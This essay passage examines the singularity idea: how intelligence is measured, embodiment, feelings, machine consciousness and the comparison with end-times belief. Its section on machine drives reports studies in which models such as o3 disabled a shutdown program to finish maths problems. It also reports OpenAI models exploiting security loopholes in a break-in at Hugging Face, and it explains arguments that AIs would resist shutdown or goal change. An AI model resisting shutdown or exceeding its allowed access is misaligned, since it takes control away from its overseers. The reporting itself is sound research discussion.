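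Suppose a machine scores 95 out of 100 at mathematics and 20 at housework, and a person scores 40 and 90. If mathematics counts for 80% of the total, the machine wins by 80 to 50. If it counts for 20%, the person wins by 80 to 35.

Legg and Hutter's formula uses K to fix the weights, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can change the scores drastically, and they called the measure "entirely subjective".

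*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of views. At one end, realists think intelligence is a single capacity that researchers can measure in any system. At the other, pluralists think there are many capacities, which depend on context and do not reduce to one number. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose 14 co-authors include Legg and Hutter, seems closer to the realist end. It places AGI and superintelligence on a "continuum of machine intelligence" that ends in a theoretical "Universal AI".

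The pluralists have the better argument, and it weakens some versions of the singularity idea. Chalmers's AI++ is as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse, a comparison that requires measuring distances on a single scale of intelligence. Good's definition is safer because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task comes out ahead however we weight the tasks. Most growth models of self-improvement are also safer, since they track research output, which people can estimate without ranking minds.

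Pluralism also weakens some arguments made by critics of AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", meaning that it will be superhuman in some fields, poor in others and prone to surprising errors even where it is strong. An odd error therefore doesn't prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as being unable to detect electrical fields in water doesn't make people stupid. A high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a machine has general intelligence either.

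The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a savant system as one that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. A savant at AI research would be enough to start Good's loop of machines designing better machines.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, made the classic case that it does in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs at the time mostly applied explicit rules to symbols, and Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't work this way. For example, the rule that drivers must stop at a red light doesn't apply when a police officer is waving cars through, and a second rule listing the exceptions would have exceptions of its own. In his view, people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, so some things in any situation already matter to them.

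Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of handwritten rules. Modern networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. In a new edition of his book in 1992, he doubted that a network could generalise as people do unless it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had a human-like body. Language models are strong evidence against this, because they have no bodies but can usually tell which details of a story matter. They probably learned this from text written by people, who do have bodies, which suggests that bodies were needed to create the knowledge but not to use it.

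Gelernter similarly argues that no robot could acquire a human-like mind without growing and interacting with society as a child does. Adults treat a toddler who can walk differently from an infant who can't, so a child's body and social life develop together. He may be right, but the singularity only requires a machine to be capable, whether or not its mind is human-like.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, pointed out that life took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and react well to their surroundings, whereas writing is only a few thousand years old. He inferred that perceiving and acting are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple to add. He built his robots in layers. The lowest kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places.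 The robot didn't need a complete internal map of the world because it could sense its surroundings directly.

AI has since developed in roughly the opposite order. In July 2025 language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while robots still couldn't reliably tidy an unfamiliar room, although they were improving. *π0.5* (2025) reported that robots from the American company Physical Intelligence could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, after training that included data from about a hundred other homes.

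A contest later that year showed how far robots still had to go. The winning system scored 26% on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, with partial credit for unfinished work. *Task Adaptation of Vision-Language-Action Model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the system, which used Physical Intelligence's design. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that companies were training humanoid robots mainly on video, which contains no record of touch, although a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors.

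These results support Brooks on physical skill, at least up to late 2025, but they don't show that intellectual work requires a body. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so a self-improving system could make considerable progress before it needed physical skills.

### Does it need feelings?

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has given the best reason to think that feelings are part of intelligence. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he describes Elliot, a patient who had lost part of his frontal lobes because of a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt very little and could no longer manage his life. He might spend a whole afternoon considering how to sort some documents. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Damasio concluded that emotions normally mark some options as good or bad before people start to reason, so they don't have to weigh every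 option.

Kingson Man and Damasio (2019) apply similar ideas to AI in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*. They object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. A living thing must keep its body within survivable limits, a process called homeostasis, and its feelings reflect how well that is going. Man and Damasio propose robots with soft, vulnerable bodies full of sensors, which would have to look after themselves. Such a robot would have its own reason to prefer one outcome to another, and they expect this to help it cope with a wider range of environments.

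Elliot's case is good evidence about how human brains make decisions, but other systems may not need to make them the same way. AlphaGo Zero also has to ignore most possible moves, and it does so using learned estimates of which ones are promising. These estimates serve part of the function that Damasio attributes to emotion, though nobody supposes that the program has feelings.

AI researchers have also studied emotion, contrary to the claim that they have ignored it. Rosalind Picard of MIT named the field in her 1997 book *Affective Computing*. She drew on Damasio's work to argue that computers would need emotional abilities to be truly intelligent and to deal naturally with people.

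Language models now do very well on written tests of these abilities. In *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use for people. One question describes a man whose colleague has stolen his idea and is being praised for it, and lists several possible reactions. The models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56%.

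The tests were multiple-choice, so they show that the models know what people usually feel and what usually helps. Real people are harder to read. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on faces and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, so a program that relied on scowls would miss most anger.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a leading sceptic about machine consciousness, accepts that machines can be intelligent. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he allows that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may count as the real thing, because intelligence is broadly about doing. Computers play a version of chess, for example, even though they lack a human understanding of the game. But he thinks some forms of intelligence may depend on properties of living tissue that silicon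 can't reproduce.

Machines therefore probably don't need bodies or feelings to be generally intelligent at intellectual work. The claim that they do is more convincing for manual work, and perhaps for jobs like nursing, where answering written questions well is only a small part of the skill.

### Could such a machine be conscious?

A machine could get every question on an emotional intelligence test right and still feel nothing. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Talty for his Smithsonian magazine article, "If a computer tells you, 'I know how you feel,' it's lying." He reasoned that a computer can't have the experiences that teach people what it is like to feel human.

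In his Commentary essay "The Closing of the Scientific Mind", extracted at length by PJ Media, Gelernter says that being conscious of something involves both having information about it and experiencing it. A camera can record that a wall is turquoise, but seeing turquoise also feels a certain way. Gelernter argues that computers only turn one batch of information into another, and that feelings are not information. He describes wistfulness on a warm summer morning, for example, as "simply a way to be".

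The claim that feelings contain no information is hard to accept. People learn something about the state of their bodies from feeling hungry. Gelernter himself says emotions help people reach decisions, and quotes a Jane Austen character who goes to the window to "feel how he ought to behave". A feeling that can guide a decision must carry some information. But his broader distinction still holds. He describes how an embarrassed person blushes, notices the blush and becomes more embarrassed. An engineer could build a machine with the same feedback loop, and we still wouldn't know whether it felt embarrassed.

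Many philosophers reply with functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Pain, for example, is the state that injury usually causes and that makes a creature pull away and avoid the same thing in future. On this view, a silicon system would be in pain if it had a state that did all of this and had the right connections to its other states. Computational functionalism adds that performing the right computation is enough to have a mental state.

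A well-known thought experiment supports this view. Surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the cells did, so her behaviour never changes. Replacing one cell would surely not end her consciousness, and it is hard to see why any later replacement would. If she is still conscious after the last cell is replaced, silicon can support consciousness.

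Seth doubts that such chips are possible. Brain cells communicate partly through nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in too many places to be feasible. Some brain cells also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals, which makes it hard to separate their signaling from their upkeep. Seth also repeats the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the thought experiment assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on living cells, the woman's consciousness would change as the surgeons worked, even if she never noticed.

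Simulating something also doesn't usually produce it. "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," Seth writes. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, answers that a simulated calculator does add numbers. Both examples are correct, so the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like rain or addition. Seth says he has made computational functionalism less plausible but has not disproved it.

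Seth's positive case starts with the theory that the brain perceives the world by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to keep the body alive. Seth thinks that emotions come from these predictions, and that a basic feeling of being alive may lie beneath all other experience. Even a single cell has to keep regenerating its own parts, which a computer doesn't do. He therefore argues that only living things are conscious, although he allows that they might not have to be carbon-based.

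In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner responds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. For example, Man and Damasio's robots would regulate their own bodies without being alive in the usual sense.

Other researchers look for signs of consciousness in AI systems. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. One is a limited "workspace" that makes its contents available to all parts of the system. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among AI systems of the time, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that met the indicators. As Seth points out, they assumed computational functionalism, so such a system would not persuade people who reject that view.

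The theories behind the indicators are also far from settled. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published a test of two leading ones using brain recordings from 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can detect their own internal states. He found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported a thought when he had inserted nothing. This is evidence that the model can monitor some of what happens inside it, but such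 monitoring doesn't show that it is conscious, since a car also monitors its own oil pressure.

Asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't help much, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing about consciousness. Schneider's proposed test would keep an AI under development away from the internet, so that it couldn't learn what people mean by consciousness and then fake it. Researchers would then look for signs such as a sense of self or an ability to mourn. Patrick Lin doubts that even this would work. He told Talty that AI minds would differ so much from ours that we could learn nothing from their behaviour. Many people will make up their minds without a test. Schneider expected that within 10 to 20 years, old people would insist that their caregiver robots were sentient.

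Intelligent machines might therefore lack what matters about minds, though nobody can yet confirm this or rule it out. That possibility isn't an argument against the singularity happening, because most of the definitions don't require machines to feel anything. But it could change how we judge the result, since if the machines that replaced us felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy what they built. Chalmers told Talty that a takeover by unconscious robots would be "about as disastrous and bleak a scenario as one could imagine".

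### Would a machine without drives be harmless?

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the reassuring argument well in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He says people seek power because they evolved to compete, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Engineers could therefore build an intelligent machine without making it ambitious. Riemer and Peter say that current systems have no goals of their own. Even an AI agent's goal has to be stored outside the model, and other software supplies it again at every step. The model does nothing without that software and the prompt.

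Nick Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, implies that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine ambitious, kind or sensible.

Bostrom adds that many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. A machine will usually achieve more if it keeps running, prevents people from changing its goal and acquires more resources, whether or not it fears death or enjoys being rich. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that.

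Russell also explains why consciousness makes no difference to the danger. Suppose an expert examines a program and finds that it will carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program will also be conscious would give her no reason to change her prediction. The program is dangerous because it is competent, and it can be competent without feeling anything, just as a chess program can beat people without enjoying the game.

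The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't show that the machines companies build will have dangerous goals. Models that learn from human writing may pick up human values along with human skills. A machine might also put obeying a shutdown order ahead of finishing its task. We need evidence from real systems to know how often dangerous goals or resistance to shutdown occur.

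Some of the evidence comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program. In the group's first tests, OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

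Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) repeated the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and made it clear to the models that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The resistance disappeared, which suggests the models had probably been trying to finish their work rather than to survive. It is reassuring that clearer instructions were enough for those models. But the result also counts against the idea that machines without drives are harmless, since a model had disabled its own off switch to finish some mathematics problems.

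The Hugging Face break-in is a more serious example. Riemer and Peter say that OpenAI's models were simply trying to solve their test and found security loopholes, and they blame OpenAI's poor security rather than an emerging superintelligence. That is probably right, but Hugging Face still suffered a real break-in. Riemer and Peter also write that machines sometimes "run in directions we forgot to fence off", and that this is worth worrying about.

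Companies may also decide to give machines the drives they now lack. If Man and Damasio are right that a robot copes better when it has to look after itself, companies will have a commercial reason to build such robots. Man and Damasio hope that linking a robot's feelings to people's feelings would make it behave well. A robot that had to look after itself but lacked this link would have an interest in its own survival and no particular concern for human survival.

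## Is alarm about the singularity a kind of end-times belief?

Some critics study the people who expect machines to transform the world, and find their story familiar. In the story these critics describe, an abrupt change will soon end ordinary life, and humanity will either escape death or perish. Preachers were telling versions of it long before anyone built a computer. The novelist Ken MacLeod popularised the joke that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, God will lift the faithful off the Earth.

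The comparison with end-times belief could explain why the idea of the singularity attracts or frightens people. Some critics also treat it as a reason to think the idea is false, but that requires a further argument. The comparison also fits Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity, better than it fits the people who fear it.

### Eschatology and the millennium

Eschatology is religious teaching about the end of the world or of history. People with apocalyptic beliefs think this end is near. Millenarians, or millennialists, expect a perfect world to follow it, and are named for the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes finds such beliefs across Europe and Asia. Chinese peasants, for example, followed rebels who claimed to be the next Buddha. He also includes secular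 versions, such as the Marxist expectation that capitalism would impoverish everyone and then give way to a workers' paradise. Hughes is a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, so he is not writing as a hostile outsider.

The followers of William Miller, an American farmer and lay preacher, show how such a belief can survive a failed prediction. Miller calculated from biblical numbers that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. When Christ did not return, many of them left, but some decided that the date was right and that Christ had instead begun a new task in heaven, where nobody on Earth could see it. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of this group.

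Hughes classifies Christian millennialists by what they think people can do. Premillennialists believe the world must first get worse and that nobody can change the timetable. Postmillennialists believe people have to build the good society themselves. Amillennialists believe the good society has already begun, even though bad things still happen.

Counterparts in AI are easy to find. Kurzweil writes as if nothing could stop technological progress, many safety researchers think a good outcome depends on solving certain problems first, and Altman says the singularity is already here. But a scheme that fits such different attitudes would probably fit almost any view of the future, so a match means little on its own.

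### How close is the likeness?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. He then looks for the same elements in popular science books, mainly those of Moravec and Kurzweil.

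Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds all the features of end-times belief in writers such as Moravec. For these writers, the body causes alienation because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Their new world is cyberspace, which they expect people to enter by uploading, which means copying the pattern of their brains into a computer. They think machines with enough computing power could even bring back the dead by simulating them in detail. Almost all of these writers reject the God of the Bible, but they give technological evolution a similar role, because they believe it will reach its goal whatever people do.

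The parallels are real, and Kurzweil has acknowledged some of them. He calls his work a "spiritual quest", and *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke photograph of him holding a sign with the title on it, like a street prophet. But Geraci's evidence concerns a handful of popular authors who promise a great deal, and he notes that even they disagree; Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. For his book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci also drew on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the virtual world Second Life. These interviews can show how far the ideas have spread among the people he met, but not how common they are among AI researchers.

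Scholars of religion also see differences. According to Geraci and Robinson, Noreen Herzfeld observed that advocates of a digital afterlife are at odds with most of what Christianity promises. Kurzweil expects engineers to build the eternal life that Christians hope to receive from God.

The source of the likeness is harder to establish. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI back to medieval monks' belief that the practical arts could help restore the perfection Adam had lost. Hughes calls the book "somewhat overwrought". The philosopher John Gray argues in *Black Mass* (2007) that modern utopian politics continued Christian hopes for the end times in secular form, and he has since extended this argument to people who expect technology to defeat death.

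Geraci supports the inheritance theory with a comparison to Japan, where Shinto allows for spiritual power in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers offered flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, which his tradition attributes to everything. Geraci infers that religion affects how a culture receives its machines, and that the Western story of escape from the body is only one of several possible stories.

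That is plausible, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and two countries are a small sample. Hughes's examples also count against the idea that hopes for the singularity come specifically from Christianity. If people in China and India developed similar hopes independently, Kurzweil might have too, because he needed only a fear of death and a faith in engineering.

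### Hope and alarm

Alarm about the singularity grew out of hope for it, partly within a single movement. In 1991 Mark Potts, a member of an optimistic group of transhumanists called the Extropians, defined a "Singularitarian" as anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky used the word for people who regarded the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event and worked to bring it about. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to make the singularity happen sooner.

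Within eight months, Yudkowsky began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be good. He turned to the problem of making such a machine friendly, and the institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil stayed hopeful, and his 2005 book defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Singularity University, a school for executives and entrepreneurs, opened on a NASA site in 2009.

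The features that critics usually list fit the two camps differently:

| Feature | Miller's followers | Kurzweil's hope | Yudkowsky's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imminent break in history | Christ's return in 1844 | The singularity in 2045 | Superintelligence, perhaps soon, with no fixed date |
| Salvation or destruction | Salvation for the faithful, destruction for the rest | Mostly salvation | Destruction of everyone |
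| A new body or immortality | Yes | Yes, through uploading and medicine | No part of the prediction |
| A small group that knows | Readers of prophecy | People who understand exponential growth | At first a few researchers, now many outside their circle |
| Dates that move | From 1843 to 1844 | Unchanged since 2005 | Other alarmed forecasters move theirs in both directions |

The biggest difference is who is saved. An article from the Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* describes a time of trouble, in both religious and technological stories, that usually only the worthy survive. Moravec comes close to this in a passage that Hughes quotes, where he warns that humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" may be eaten by more advanced beings. Yudkowsky, by contrast, predicts that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including those who had believed in the danger.

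Hughes finds few religious movements that predicted an end with nothing better to follow. Even Ragnarok, the Norse battle in which gods and humans perish, leaves some survivors and a new Earth. Fear of an end without redemption became widespread only in more secular times, especially after the invention of nuclear weapons. Alarm about AI is therefore more like fear of nuclear war than like the Book of Revelation.

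People alarmed about the singularity still share some of its hopes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think that a superintelligence that shared human values could bring extremely long lives and a flourishing civilisation in space. The philosopher Émile Torres, who once supported these ideas, thinks this hope explains the fear. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes a "techno-utopian" plan whose supporters began to worry, as AGI came closer, that it might backfire. The timing doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who changed his mind around 2001, when nobody was close to AGI. But Torres is right that the catastrophe looks even worse to someone who thinks it would also deprive humanity of a paradise.

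Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym in the title, TESCREAL, in 2023. As DAIR's *TESCREAL* explains, it stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping schools of thought about improving humanity, reasoning better, doing the most good and protecting the distant future. In their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race for AGI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Even if this claim about why people want to build AGI is entirely correct, AI systems might still learn to build better AI systems.

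For *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), the anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligence, and found a mixture of optimism and anxiety. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong in 2010, in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and some readers reported real distress. The punishment resembles a hell for people who have heard the gospel and ignored it, and Singler compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God in case he exists. Such fieldwork is good evidence that religious patterns of thought occur in these groups, but few people who worry about AI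 take the basilisk seriously.

### What can a resemblance prove?

The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Rejecting the structure because dreams are unreliable would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Kekulé's dream was a poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists later found much better ones. Similarly, even if Kurzweil hopes for the singularity because he wants to see his dead father again, his hope doesn't affect how fast the price of computing falls.

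People's feelings don't settle whether the alarm is justified either. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker warns that talk of catastrophe can make people anxious and fatalistic. A LessWrong essay, *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, replies that emotions have no bearing on whether a claim about existential risk is true, though they matter a great deal for getting people to act on it.

The fallacy can also be used against the critics. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the attack on millenarianism comes from a narrow tradition of theological and ideological debate in the early and mid-twentieth century. That origin doesn't make the attack wrong, just as the resemblance to Revelation doesn't make Kurzweil wrong.

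In his 2008 essay "The Genetic Fallacy", Yudkowsky agreed that the origin of a belief does not refute it but added that origins can still be evidence. He argued that people who learn that a belief came from an unreliable source should check whether they have any other reason to hold it.

Suppose a doubter gives a doctrine a 10% chance of being true, then learns that a group of clever people believe it. If they would be six times as likely to believe it when it was true as when it was false, she should raise her estimate to 40%. But if the doctrine is so comforting or exciting that they would be only 1.2 times as likely, she should raise it only to about 12%. The comparison with religion is therefore a good reason to give less weight to the fact that people believe in the singularity, but not to measurements she can check for herself.

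*One Half a Manifesto* (2000), by the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, illustrates the difference. It lists six beliefs that Lanier found among his colleagues and called "cybernetic totalism". They include that people are only patterns of information and that Darwin's theory explains all creativity. The last is belief in an "eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes", perhaps around 2020, when computers overwhelm people.

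Lanier also objected that software was not getting much better even as chips got faster, a technical point he hoped people would judge separately. His old laptop had taken an hour to index its files, while his far more powerful new one took all night, partly because the number of files had grown faster than the computer's ability to read them. He added that people had shown no sign of being able to write software that could start designing its own successors.

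He was right to doubt the 2020 date. But developers got around much of the software problem by training models instead of writing their rules by hand, and models now write most of the code at Anthropic. The evidence about software has changed enormously since 2000, but anyone who judged belief in the singularity by its resemblance to religion would have had no reason to notice, because it resembles religion about as much as it did then.

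*One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil's reply on Edge, accepts at least one of Lanier's six objections, that some technologists dismiss subjective experience. A person can evidently expect the cataclysm without holding all the beliefs Lanier criticizes.

In November 2026, The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* applied the comparison to Anthropic, calling the company's prospectus the closest thing the belief system behind the AI boom has to "a written creed". The article's examples include the company's statement that humans can now build intelligence, its forecast that AI will transform the economy more than electricity or industrialisation did, and its wish for Claude to have a secure sense of its own identity. The article ends by quoting Augustine's advice to believe in order to understand.

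The description suits the document's tone, and the economic forecast goes far beyond the company's evidence. But The Nation also says that most investors are betting on market dominance rather than on "Anthropic's theology", so these beliefs explain less of the investment than the title suggests. The article does not discuss METR's measurements of Anthropic's progress. A prospectus is also an unusual creed, since it carries legal risk and Anthropic amended this one twice in November.

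The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker makes a broader case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that turns every problem into a technical one, makes its promoters rich and promises them a way to transcend death. He also argues that exponential trends always end and that Mars would be a terrible place to live. These physical arguments are a stronger challenge to the predictions than his account of billionaires' motives, because their strength does not depend on those motives.

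The strongest argument from this comparison uses the record of past prophecies. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, points out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and asks why anyone should believe the latest ones, though he notes that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to actual technological achievements. This record is a good reason for suspicion, but it counts more against hopeful predictions than alarming ones. People would be living in paradise if someone had correctly predicted it, but nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Human survival therefore can't show that predictions of extinction always fail, but it doesn't support them either, so they still need evidence of their own.

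People have also predicted smaller disasters correctly. In 2008, Hughes wondered whether governments had too little apocalyptic anxiety about new infectious diseases to take them seriously. Covid-19 killed millions of people twelve years later.

### Errors that the comparison predicts

The comparison is most useful when researchers can use it to predict particular mistakes and then look for them. Hughes names four: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, a fatalistic belief that nothing people do will matter, and a messianic belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. He finds them both among people who hope for a technological paradise and among people who fear a technological catastrophe. He also warns that someone who seems biased may still be right. Apocalyptic anxiety was justified during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance.

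Wishful thinking about dates is one mistake that can be tested for. Kevin Kelly said that people tend to predict a technological escape from death just in time for themselves. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, his predicted date for the singularity, and he could hope to live that long if medicine improves as quickly as he expects. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found no sign that forecasters adjusted their dates to their own life expectancy. But more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Rather than hoping to be rescued themselves, forecasters seem to choose dates near enough to interest people but far enough away to avoid embarrassment.

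Resistance to disproof would be more serious. The textbook case is weaker than it looks. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and his colleagues, described a small group in Chicago that expected a flood in December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. It reported that the failed prediction made members more eager to convert others. In 2025 the researcher Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the group had fallen apart, that its leader had recanted and that Festinger's team had misreported what happened. Even committed believers may change their minds more readily than psychologists once thought.

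Kurzweil shows some signs of this resistance. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86% correct or essentially correct. When Armstrong asked volunteers to assess the predictions from the same book, they judged fewer than half true. Some of the gap comes from vague wording, but someone other than the forecaster should judge the predictions.

The evidence from people who are alarmed is mixed. The AI Futures Project has moved its predicted dates both earlier and later, and explained each change. Yudkowsky reversed his position on whether to hurry towards superintelligence, and his institute said in 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed. It has since turned to campaigning for an international halt.

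Yudkowsky's belief in the danger has been more stable. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, argued that GPT-4's good understanding of human values was evidence against earlier warnings from Yudkowsky and his colleagues that those values would be hard to specify. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. But if the danger remains whether or not a model understands human values, Yudkowsky needs to say what other evidence would count against it.

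Hughes also expects millennialists to neglect politics. This fits Kurzweil, who says the trends he documents continued through wars and depressions, but not the AI company researchers who signed the July 2026 statement to governments, or Yudkowsky, who has campaigned for a treaty.

The messianic error fits the AI companies better than their critics. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. The argument may be correct, but it flatters Anthropic and helps the company earn a lot of money, so it deserves unusually careful checking.

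Very high stakes can also make almost any harm seem acceptable, which Hughes associates with millenarian violence. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Truthdig presents this as support for military action even at the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty, which is very different from a sect attacking its enemies. Still, someone who thinks the alternative is human extinction can justify risks that others would reject, so the estimate of that danger has to be very reliable.

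When people act on an alarm, it becomes harder to tell afterwards whether the alarm was right. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and would fail on 1 January 2000. Some people bought guns and generators, and some Christians saw a sign of the end times. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and little went wrong on the day. Hughes counts the effort as a success but notes that experts still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary. Anyone who looked only at the failed prediction would have grouped the programmers with the Millerites.

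### How the accused defend themselves

In *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), Bostrom accepted that transhumanism might give people some of what they seek in religion, such as a sense of purpose, but said that transhumanists rely on reason and technology rather than supernatural powers. He also helped edit the book that contains Hughes's criticism, and a sect would not normally help publish dissent from its own beliefs.

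People do not always follow the methods they state, so their predictions matter more. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, published their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky's was above 16% and Christiano's below 8%. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should then have favoured Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. This is fairly weak evidence, and it concerns the speed of progress rather than the chance of extinction. But Miller's prophecy could not be assessed this way, because he gave no odds.

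Yudkowsky has also bet on the end of the world. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The bet is weak evidence of sincerity, because it amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, and a person with no fear of AI might accept those terms.

The best reply is that concern has spread to people outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks and had no connection with the Singularitarians. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away, and no longer thought so. He changed his mind because of what the models could do. The views of such people aren't completely independent, since many of them have read Bostrom or Russell, but they did not start with a belief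 they needed to defend.

### Four questions to ask of a prediction

The accusation is too general to apply to everybody who uses the word "singularity". These questions help to separate a religious-style claim from an empirical one:

- Does it name a mechanism whose parts people can check separately?
- What could people observe, before the final event, that would make it less likely?
- Do its supporters change their estimates when the evidence goes against them?
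- Do people who don't share their hopes or their social circle reach similar conclusions?

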